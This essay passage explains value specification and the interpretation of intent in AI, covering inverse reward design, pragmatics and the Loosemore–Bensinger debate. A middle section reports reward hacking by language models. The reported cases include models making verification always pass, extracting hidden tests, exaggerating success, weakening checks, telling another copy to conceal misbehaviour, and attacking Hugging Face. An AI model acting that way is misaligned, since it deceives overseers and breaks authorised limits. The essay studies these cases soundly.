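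In simulations where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered it much less often than a literal one did. The method still worked when Alice defined the goal using raw sensor readings and the robot had no lava detector. It worked less well when she defined the goal using the labels of a classifier that sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to use a simple weighting of the raw readings to explain behaviour planned from those labels, which made it harder to identify what it should be unsure about.

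Tom's instruction about the phone resembles Alice's reward function. He was thinking of sales calls, so his words are poor evidence about calls from the hospital. But the optimiser has to know what he was thinking of. His daughter was already in hospital when he spoke, so an optimiser that assumed he had considered his whole situation would conclude that he meant to block the hospital's calls too.

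But a robot that uses this method to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having it ask follow-up questions. They add that the intended goal has to be among the candidates, and that their model doesn't cover designers who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting them state a separate goal for each environment. The robot then combines these goals, treating each as evidence.

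### What a speaker could have said instead

The inverse reward design paper compares its method to the way people understand one another. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners interpret a remark by considering what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true when all of them are, but it suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would normally say so.

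The rational speech act model turns this into Bayesian inference. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words mean. This listener gives "some but not all" and "all" equal probability after hearing "some", and is certain of "all" after hearing "all". The model then adds a speaker, who picks each true sentence in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give to the truth after hearing it. If all the apples are red, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. If only some are red, "some" is the speaker's only true option.

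| The apples | Speaker says "some" | Speaker says "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Some but not all are red | 1 | 0 |
| All are red | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A real listener who hears "some" reasons about why this speaker chose that word. The odds that some apples are not red become 3 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%. An optimiser could reason about Tom in the same way. With his daughter in hospital, it would be surprising if he wanted to block even the hospital's calls, so he would probably have said so if he did.

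People can also work out what a speaker means and then ignore it. Psychologists who study loopholes, including Sophie Bridgers and Tomer Ullman, look at cases such as a child who hears "time to put the tablet down", lays it on a table and keeps watching. A tenant who agrees to do some weeding and pulls up three weeds is doing the same thing. Both understood the request, so "you know what I mean" can work on them, as it does on the child who pretends not to understand a question about homework.

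When someone with a rat problem says "bring me rat tails", a person infers that the aim is fewer rats. A machine that maximises a fixed score, such as a point per tail, has no reason to look for an aim behind the points, and might breed rats whatever anyone adds to the request. Adding "you know what I mean" could make a difference to a robot that uses inverse reward design, because that robot treats the score as evidence of the aim. But the phrase won't correct a robot that has really misunderstood the aim, rather than pretended to, because it only refers the robot back to its own wrong conclusion.

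### When people are not teaching

Reasoning about what someone could have said or done goes wrong if they weren't choosing their words or actions to inform anyone. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a robot that assumes people are teaching it with one that assumes they are simply pursuing their goals. In one example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. The table assumes the robot began with even odds that walking on the grass was allowed.

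| Robot's assumption | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Chance of pavement if grass is off limits | Robot's new probability that grass is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is just walking | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The person is teaching | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A teacher who knew that grass was fine would walk on it to show this. Someone who is just walking takes the pavement half the time even when grass is fine, and a robot that expects a lesson will then become certain, wrongly, that grass is not fine. The opposite mistake is milder. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just walking learns less than it could, but its beliefs still move towards the truth.

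Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in any game where the two players share the same payoff. From best to worst, the combinations are:

teacher with a robot that expects teaching ≥ teacher with a robot that doesn't ≥ non-teacher with a robot that doesn't ≥ non-teacher with a robot that expects teaching

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because teaching is defined as behaviour that helps the robot that does not expect it.

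They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after seeing it. As the proof predicts, the robot that wrongly expected teaching inferred the safe colours less accurately than the robot that wrongly expected none. Surprisingly, the robot that expected teaching also did slightly worse when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

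One reason may be that people differ in how they teach. Only 70% of those who tried to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

A human model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with two models and nine observations. One model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but it gives the correct goals a probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the worse predictor. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the last figure, which would reverse the comparison.) A model that predicts a person's answers well, as the best digital twins do, may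 therefore still infer the wrong goals.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

The optimiser could try to learn the human model and the goal together from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why behaviour alone cannot settle both. They describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If the behaviour is π, the optimiser needs a pair for which

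p(R) = π

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Suppose Priya pays for a gym every year and seldom goes. The table gives the ordinary explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs, and a fourth that reverses the ordinary one.

| What Priya wants | How she plans | What a helpful optimiser would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be fit | She puts off effort | Help her exercise |
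| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly, one step at a time | Keep everything as it is |
| To avoid everything she does | She always picks what she wants least | Stop her doing any of it |
| To be unfit | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, and puts off effort | Make her unfit |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Listening to her doesn't help either, because speech is behaviour too. If she says she wishes she went more often, a planner that always works against her wants would also produce that remark.

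Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. That preference was enough to choose plus over quus, but it fails here. Suppose the shortest complete description of Priya's behaviour is a million bits long, and simple operations such as "apply this planner to that reward" add 100 bits. Any pair that produces her behaviour becomes a description of it once those 100 bits are added, so no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Each degenerate pair needs only the description of her behaviour plus a few simple operations. If those operations take 100 bits, the pair is 1,000,100 bits long, which is almost as short as any pair can be.

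Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the ordinary explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each of Priya's biases is and when it applies. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of language for the descriptions, since someone could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation is one character long. The last row of the table is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very few bits. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a Priya who wants to be fit from one who wants the opposite.

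People interpret Priya easily and often agree about her. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an optimiser needs some too, because it cannot get them from observation alone.

### How accurate the human model must be

Most methods avoid the degenerate pairs by assuming a particular human model, but no such model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much a slightly wrong model degrades the inferred goal. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

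An arbitrarily small mistake in some parts of the model can produce an error of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. One such part is the discount rate, which describes how much less people care about later rewards. Suppose that Ben is indifferent between 95 points now and 100 points next year, so his yearly discount factor is 0.95. An optimiser that assumes 0.96 calculates that the later reward is worth 96 points to him now, so it explains his indifference by inferring that he dislikes something about waiting, by 1 point. If the choice is between 9,500 and 10,000 points, the imaginary dislike grows to 100 points and could outweigh things that Ben does care about. They also proved a similar result for small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes.

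Mistakes about β in the Boltzmann model don't cause this kind of harm. If the optimiser assumes twice the true β, it infers rewards half as large but in the same order.

These results rule out a guarantee of accuracy for every possible reward function, but they don't show how often large errors occur. If the person's real reward function is a plausible one, restricting the optimiser to plausible reward functions might remove the worst cases. Experiments are also more encouraging than the theorems. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that in 2021 Chan and colleagues found large errors when the model of the human was wrong, but smaller ones as the model improved.

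More recent work finds ambiguity even where the human model has the right form. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people who choose noisily but well. Their choices depend only on differences in value between options, so raising the value of every option at a given point by the same amount does not change what they do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for picking one reward function from those that fit the person's choices, but neither convention is evidence that the chosen function is the person's own.

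*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines a common source of data, in which people say which of two options they prefer. It allows for people who pay little attention or lean towards one option by default:

log-odds of choosing the first option = attention × difference in value + default

Suppose people choose the first option 73% of the time, so the log-odds are about 1. They might give the choice their full attention (1), have no default, and value the first option 1 point more than the second. With the same attention, they might instead value it 2 points less but have a default of 3 in its favour. Or they might give the choice no attention (0) and have a default of 1 in favour of the first option. More comparisons of the same kind, a larger model or a prior probability for each reward can't by themselves distinguish these explanations.

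George's beliefs could also explain his actions. He might refuse help because he wants to be alone, or because he thinks the optimiser charges for it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to what the observed agent believes about the world, and examines which actions that agent might take in new situations, given everything the observer can't rule out.

### What weak assumptions and richer data can do

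An optimiser can make assumptions about people without committing to one exact human model. For example, George's optimiser could treat its original assumptions as the most likely, but allow a 10% chance that he always says "Don't trouble yourself", whatever he wants.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of twenty refusals | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be left alone, refuses 60% of the time | 45% | 0.00004 | Under 0.1% |
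| Wants help, refuses 40% of the time | 45% | 0.00000001 | Under 0.1% |
| Wants to be left alone, always refuses | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| Wants help, always refuses | 5% | 1 | 50% |

Under this weaker assumption, the optimiser starts with an even chance that George wants help instead of a false certainty, so it has a reason to look for other evidence. If George then leaves his shopping list where the optimiser will see it, and people who want help are ten times as likely to do that as people who don't, the probability that he wants help rises to 91%. The optimiser no longer has to be right about manners to reach this conclusion, as long as it is roughly right about lists.

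Combining different kinds of evidence helps because they tend to be wrong in different ways. Observing someone in several environments also removes some of the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate note in their survey of earlier work. Sometimes the optimiser can safely assume part of the answer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a server in a game who gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Since the server clearly wants to win, an observer can infer the server's beliefs from their choices.

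This is a strong reply to the claim that Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes learning what people want hopeless. Their result rules out learning without any assumptions about people, and they hope that a few minimal ones will be enough. The reply is weaker when the optimiser relies on an unrecognised assumption. George's optimiser recovered because somebody had put "always refuses" on its list of explanations.

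The optimiser also may not need to know everything about what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2021 which found that some, but not all, predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. For example, the optimiser can carry George's bags without knowing whether he wants help because of his back or because he dislikes crowds, but it would need to know which before arranging for him to stop going to shops altogether.

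## Whether better understanding solves the problem

Tom's and George's optimisers make mistakes that few people would make. Anyone who knew that Tom's daughter was in hospital would let the hospital's calls through. Some critics therefore argue that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what a wisher meant. Those who disagree usually accept that it would know, but deny that this is enough to make it do what the wisher meant.

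### The nanny and the dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes the critics' case against stories in which well-meant machines go wrong. In one story, a machine meant to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, from Yudkowsky, a machine learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Bill Hibbard had already objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

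Yudkowsky answered, in passages that Loosemore quotes, that a machine has no separate part that reads its code and reinterprets it when the programmer has made a mistake. Loosemore replied that it doesn't need one, because programmers could add checking code that compares the machine's motivation with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had recommended the same thing, but warned that programmers can get the checking code wrong too. For example, a machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would have to consult them before rewiring their brains.

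Whether he is right depends on how the programmers write the check. Rewiring them first breaks a rule that forbids any action until they have approved it, but earns points if the check rewards their satisfaction. The prohibition is safer, although the machine can still influence the programmers' answer by how it asks, as Tom's optimiser does under the persuaded reading.

Loosemore mainly criticises an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine built on this assumption never considers that its reasoning may be wrong, even when its programmers protest. But a very intelligent machine would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its calculations short. It would therefore know that it makes mistakes while behaving as if it made none. Loosemore thinks it would notice this contradiction and redesign itself so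 that many weak constraints guided its behaviour instead of one explicit goal. He adds that nobody has built a rigidly logical machine with general human abilities, whereas about seven billion people already have the flexible design.

The usual reply is that a machine can doubt any of its beliefs and still go ahead. Suppose the nanny's goal is to maximise pleasure. It estimates that the drip would produce 100 units and ordinary help 60, but allows a 10% chance that the drip would produce nothing. The drip still offers an expected 90 units. The programmers' protests would change the nanny's plan only if they raised that 10% above 40%. But the protests mainly show that people do not want the drip, and people can be wrong about what would give them pleasure. To give up the plan for the programmers' reason, the nanny would have to doubt that pleasure was the right thing to maximise, and its goal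 gives it no reason to doubt that.

Loosemore's prediction is more plausible for a machine that treats "maximise pleasure" as an imperfect statement of what its programmers wanted, much as the robot in inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function. Such a machine would treat protests as evidence about what its goal is. But greater intelligence does not make a machine that simply maximises pleasure start interpreting its goal this way.

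Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the central passage, in which Bensinger argues that programmers write a system's goal while their own understanding of human values is imperfect, and the system still pursues that goal once it understands those values fully. They might add an instruction to discard the original goal when the system is clever enough to identify a better one, but they have to write that instruction too, including some test of what counts as better.

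Such an instruction resembles the interpretive clause, and pengvado's objection applies to it too. If the test is wrong, the system will use the wrong test to decide what to become. Loosemore and Bensinger are therefore arguing about whether a misreading would correct itself. Their dispute does not help a wisher who has no reading of the case, or whose better-informed versions disagree. For example, even an optimiser that understood Ruth perfectly would still have to decide what to do with her husband's manuscript.

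### What language models changed

Bensinger's argument assumes that programmers have to choose a goal before the system understands much about people. Language models partly reverse that order, because they learn a great deal from text about what people mean and value before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Bensinger has said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed some of his views, because he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans at science.

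Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. A system understands human values if it can work out what people would approve of. Its designers have specified those values if they have a function they can use to measure how good any outcome is. The system cares about the values if it acts on them. Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected advanced systems to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He claims that the researchers also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed it to be easier than they thought. A person could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average human's.

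Barnett's evidence for what the researchers expected includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, which used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. A year after making this argument, he restated it more simply, saying that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected it to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

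In his May 2024 note on the essay about wishes, Yudkowsky pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because it affects what designers have to get a system to want. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI.

Whatever the essay originally meant, the note and Barnett's main claim are compatible. Writing out human values takes a very long description, but designers need only a short one if they can write "whatever this model would approve of", just as the interpretive clause is short because it refers to the wisher. Barnett claims that a model good enough to refer to now exists. The note is about making a system adopt a goal, and referring to such a model does not do that by itself.

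Another question is how good the judge has to be. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's essay refers to the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal being. But a powerful optimiser needs a more accurate judge than ordinary life does. Suppose it considers a million plans for getting your mother out of the building, of which 1,000 are acceptable, and the judge correctly judges 99.9% of both the acceptable and the unacceptable plans. The judge would then approve 999 acceptable plans and 999 unacceptable ones.

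| Plans | Number | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,000 | 999 |
| Unacceptable | 999,000 | 999 |

Half of the approved plans are unacceptable. If the optimiser chooses the approved plan that takes her furthest from the building, it will probably choose one that the judge approved by mistake, because an explosion would throw her further than firefighters would carry her. An assistant that considers ten sensible plans would rarely have this problem. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for systems that consider a few plans of the kind people would think of, and weaker for an optimiser that searches very widely.

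His argument gives some reason to think that an optimiser given the interpretive clause will start with the intended reading. It doesn't show that an optimiser that starts with a different reading will abandon it. When the wisher has no view on how the wish applies to a case, a language model will usually still give a sensible answer, so people may not notice that it isn't the wisher's.

### Acting against an intention

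Experiments on language models can test whether a model can know what someone intended and still not act on it. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a program may be scored on whether it passes automatic tests, when the developers want a program that works. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the developers did not want.

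*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reprints a small June 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gave a model the same task with different additions to the prompt and recorded how often it hacked the reward.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only the methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
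| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to hack the reward | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the work against Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The request to use only intended methods is very close to the interpretive clause, and it did not help. It may not have done any harm either. All five figures are multiples of 5, which is consistent with METR making 20 attempts with each prompt. If so, the rise from 80% to 95% is only three attempts. But if the clause had worked, the rate should have fallen far below 80%.

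The rates alone do not show that the model knew what the designer intended, since a model that misunderstood the task could produce the same rates. The notes that many models write before they answer are better evidence. Rogero quotes examples from OpenAI's training in which one model planned to make a verification function always return true, and another wrote "Let's hack" after finding a way to skip the real work. Rogero also reports that models sometimes break an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their notes.

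Other notes are harder to interpret. Kunvar Thaman found that 72% of the reward hacking episodes in his benchmark included an explicit rationale. He took this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale might reflect a sincere misreading, like that of an optimiser with the spoken reading, or it might be closer to the excuse of the child who lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching. The notes aren't always enough to tell which, because they may not fully reflect how the model reached its decision.

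OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a conflict between the two goals more directly. They trained a model called o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then examined what it did when these differed. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as reinforcement learning progressed. This result is hard to explain as ignorance, because the researchers had supplied the information about what people wanted.

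A more recent case shows how much cheating can affect measurements of a model's ability. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

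METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
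| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also wrote that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence cheating rates. Some of the cheating may therefore reflect unclear instructions, though that is less likely when a model searches for hidden tests.

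Incidents inside OpenAI, which the company shared with METR, included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not alter its conclusions.)

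Greater ability does not reliably reduce the problem. In one study Rogero describes, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. A second showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and in a third, more capable models cheated less. Rogero is more confident that the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. In 2026, AI agents also went well beyond what their developers had authorised. The most visible case was in July, when OpenAI models attacked the repository Hugging Face. Rogero attributes the attack to an apparent attempt to cheat on their tests, not to a misreading of the task.

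Most of this evidence comes from difficult tasks with automatic scoring, where a model has an unusually strong incentive to find a shortcut. It doesn't contradict Barnett's observation that language models usually do what users mean. But the research organisation Transluce looked at records of people using coding models for real work. It found high rates of models exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

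Developers can reduce reward hacking by making tests harder to exploit, but a capable model may find new exploits. A stranger method is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. If the model has permission to reward hack, doing so doesn't violate its instructions, so it isn't learning to disobey. Rogero calls this method more successful than training only on human feedback, which had removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. He adds that inoculation prompting has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. The result suggests that what a model learns from an action can depend on whether it thinks the action is allowed.

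The models that write about hacking a test support both sides of the earlier debate. They can identify the intended reading, as Barnett's argument requires, and still act against it, as Bensinger warns. This evidence counts most against the hope that models will follow the intended reading once they understand it, without further work.

### Guessing what the request left out

A model that tries to do what the user meant still gets requests that leave things out. It can guess, or it can notice the gap and ask. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models guess. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten, and checked the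 answers against all 20.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. A reasoning model, o3-mini, guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, which somewhat supports the idea that better models need less explanation.

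The kind of requirement mattered more. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in particular circumstances. The weather warning is one of these, since a traveller needs it only when the weather is likely to be bad. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained models to follow format requirements because they are nearly universal. Models were therefore weakest where the interpretive clause would be most useful, in special cases the person writing the request had not thought about.

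Even a correct guess may be weak evidence that a model understands a particular wisher. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important for the task, so a model could score well by predicting what someone might reasonably want. Digital twins had a similar weakness, since much of their apparent accuracy came from predicting the average person.

The guesses were also unstable. When the rest of the prompt changed, how well models met unstated requirements changed more than twice as much as how well they met stated ones. When developers replaced a model with a newer version, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost double the proportion for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, for example, made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A user who relied on the earlier model's guesses would have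 had no warning, because the request had not changed and nobody had promised skimmable answers.

As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, up to 19 at once, models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by as much as 19%. The requirements could also conflict. They got better results by finding out which requirements a model already met by default and stating only the others. This improved accuracy by 4.8% on average over the alternatives and could make the prompts much shorter. The approach only works for requirements that someone has thought of and can test.

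### Noticing the gap and asking

In the travel experiment, a model could have asked the user what they wanted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this when they repair software. They took 500 real problem reports that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from, and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each that left out much of the detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It could answer questions from the full report, but had to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there.

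Each model was tested under three conditions: with the full report, with only a short version and no chance to ask questions, and with the short version and a requirement to question the simulated user. Asking questions raised the number of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the short version alone, and every model improved. However, no model did as well as it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with 89% of its full-report performance, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

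Unless they were told to ask questions, the models went ahead with the information they had, even when a great deal was missing. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged questions but let the models decide whether to ask, most models were poor at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) did well.

Even 89% accuracy may be less useful than it sounds. Suppose that 10 in every 100 requests are incomplete, and that the model misjudges 11% of the incomplete requests and 11% of the complete ones. It will ask about 8.9 incomplete requests and 9.9 complete ones, so more than half of its questions will be unnecessary. Users might then tell it to stop asking, and it would go back to guessing.

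Some models also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where in the code the fault was, received the answer, and then searched for the fault anyway. It solved 52% of the problems for which it had obtained a location and 55% of the rest. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, so this does not prove that the answers did harm. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw this rigidity in records of the model's actions. Claude Sonnet 3.5, by contrast, solved 60% of the problems when it had obtained a location and 38% when it had not.

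The experiment has limits as a test of interpretation. The simulated user always had a complete and settled account of the problem, so there was a right answer to find. A real user might not know what they wanted, or might answer differently if the model reworded the question. Some models may also have solved problems from the short version because they had seen the published solutions in training, which would make asking look less valuable than it is. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may ask more readily.

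More recent work has shifted from whether to ask questions to which questions to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) looks at a single round of questions, measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success at software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask more useful questions. This should help when the wisher has the relevant information but has not mentioned it. A wisher who has never thought about the matter may also answer, but may have formed that answer only because they were asked.

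### Principles in writing

Developers also try to settle matters in advance by writing down how a model should behave. A written principle needs interpretation just as a wish does, and usually the model has to interpret it. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how OpenAI used a model's interpretations to train it. The developers write a specification, or spec, of the behaviour they want. They show it to a model along with difficult requests and have the model reason at length about what the spec requires. Another model selects the best reasoning, and the developers train the final model on it.

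The essay says this process has a "weird infinite-loop-like quality", since a model's own judgement is used to teach it how to judge. It defends the process with a story about the occultist Aleister Crowley, who tried to stop saying "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he said it. This worked because he could already recognise the word, so he only had to train his behaviour, not his understanding of the rule. Similarly, a model that understands a rule can help train itself to follow it.

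But recognising the word "I" is much easier than recognising a harmful request. If the model misreads the spec, it will produce well-argued examples of the misreading. The model that selects the best reasoning may notice the mistake, but is less likely to if it learned to interpret language from the same material. Training on those examples would then make the misreading more consistent. This is the same loop that keeps Tom's optimiser using the spoken reading, although here people who read some of the examples could still break it.

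The essay also warns that the model might learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. The author's class did this when a history teacher graded their reflections on their homework. The pupils wrote that the work had shown them how complex history was, although they had hated it and relied on Wikipedia. OpenAI tried to prevent this by not grading the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Even so, the trained model scored only about 95% on a test of which requests to refuse, which the essay describes as the easy part of the problem.

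There is good evidence that models and people agree on what simple written requirements mean. Yang and colleagues used language models to check answers against many of their requirements, and the models agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time on average. Stating a requirement also made behaviour much more consistent. After the researchers allowed for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation in success rate when the rest of the prompt changed was 0.8 percentage points for stated requirements, compared with 7.9 for unstated ones. However, most of these requirements were fairly concrete, and people who agree on whether an answer begins with a summary may still disagree on whether it respects the reader's autonomy.

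Some principles are clear in ordinary cases but unclear in the case that matters most. The essay considers a spec that tells AI systems to obey the government. Its meaning would usually be obvious, but if two people claimed to be president after a disputed election, the model would have to decide which of them represented the government. Small differences in wording could matter too. An instruction to listen to the company's employees would make it hard for one person to seize control of the model, because many people would have to cooperate, whereas an instruction to treat the chief executive as the final authority would make it easy.

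At the time, OpenAI ranked the spec first, then instructions from the business that had built a product with the model, then instructions from the user. Such a ranking determines which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, but the model must first interpret both to tell whether they conflict.

The essay also imagines a spec that tells the model to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, the goal from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, and act on it, joking that "It's a language model. It'll come up with something!" The model will produce an answer whether or not there is a single informed verdict to find, and readers can't tell from a fluent answer whether there is one. Yudkowsky's design included measures of spread and muddle that were meant to detect cases where there isn't. A developer could approximate these measures by asking the model many times, with the facts in different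 orders, and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning.

A different approach, which the essay credits to the alignment researcher Jan Leike, bases the interpretation on jury debates instead of the model's own opinion. A jury of ordinary people debates a difficult question, with help from experts, and votes. Developers train the model on records of many such debates, and the model simulates a debate whenever a new question comes up. The simulated verdict has a better claim to represent people than the model's unaided opinion, at least on questions like those the real juries discussed. On a new question, the model is again predicting what people would say. The choice of jurors also affects the result, and the essay suggests that companies would be tempted to select jurors who gave the answers they wanted.

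### What coherence can establish

A spec could also include a rule for its own interpretation, such as preferring the reading that makes the whole document most coherent. Judges and scholars often read difficult texts this way, and it works well for some mistakes. If one care home rule forbids waking residents at night and another requires giving Mrs Lane her medicine at midnight, a sensible reader concludes that the first rule has an exception.

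It works less well when the document has more than one coherent reading. Suppose the care home gives an AI assistant two principles: respect residents' choices, and keep residents safe. A diabetic resident asks for a large slice of cake. Each principle can be read broadly or narrowly, which makes four combinations.

| "Respect residents' choices" covers | "Keep residents safe" covers | What the assistant should do about the cake |
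|---|---|---|
| All choices | Harm from other people | Serve it |
| All choices | Any harm | Both serve it and refuse it |
| Choices that do not endanger health | Any harm | Refuse it |
| Choices that do not endanger health | Harm from other people | Nothing in the principles decides |

Incoherence is a reason against the combination that requires the assistant both to serve the cake and to refuse it. A preference for complete guidance might be a reason against the one that leaves the matter open. The remaining two are equally coherent, but the assistant should serve the cake under one and refuse it under the other.

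More text may make it possible to choose between these readings. If the home's principles also allow residents to refuse medicine, serving the cake fits the document better. Explanations and worked examples are useful because they give evidence of what the writers meant that the principles alone don't. But if the managers never discussed such cases, or disagree about whether to serve the cake, the assistant itself has supplied the most coherent reading. That reading may be a good one, and someone has to decide, so the assistant's only mistake would be to report it as what the managers had meant.

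A preference for coherence can also favour readings that leave out part of what a principle means. The two principles would never conflict if the assistant read "respect residents' choices" as a reminder to be polite. Armstrong's example of cultures and individual freedom has the same structure. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the most coherent reading that still takes every principle seriously, and the assistant would then have to interpret what taking a principle seriously means.

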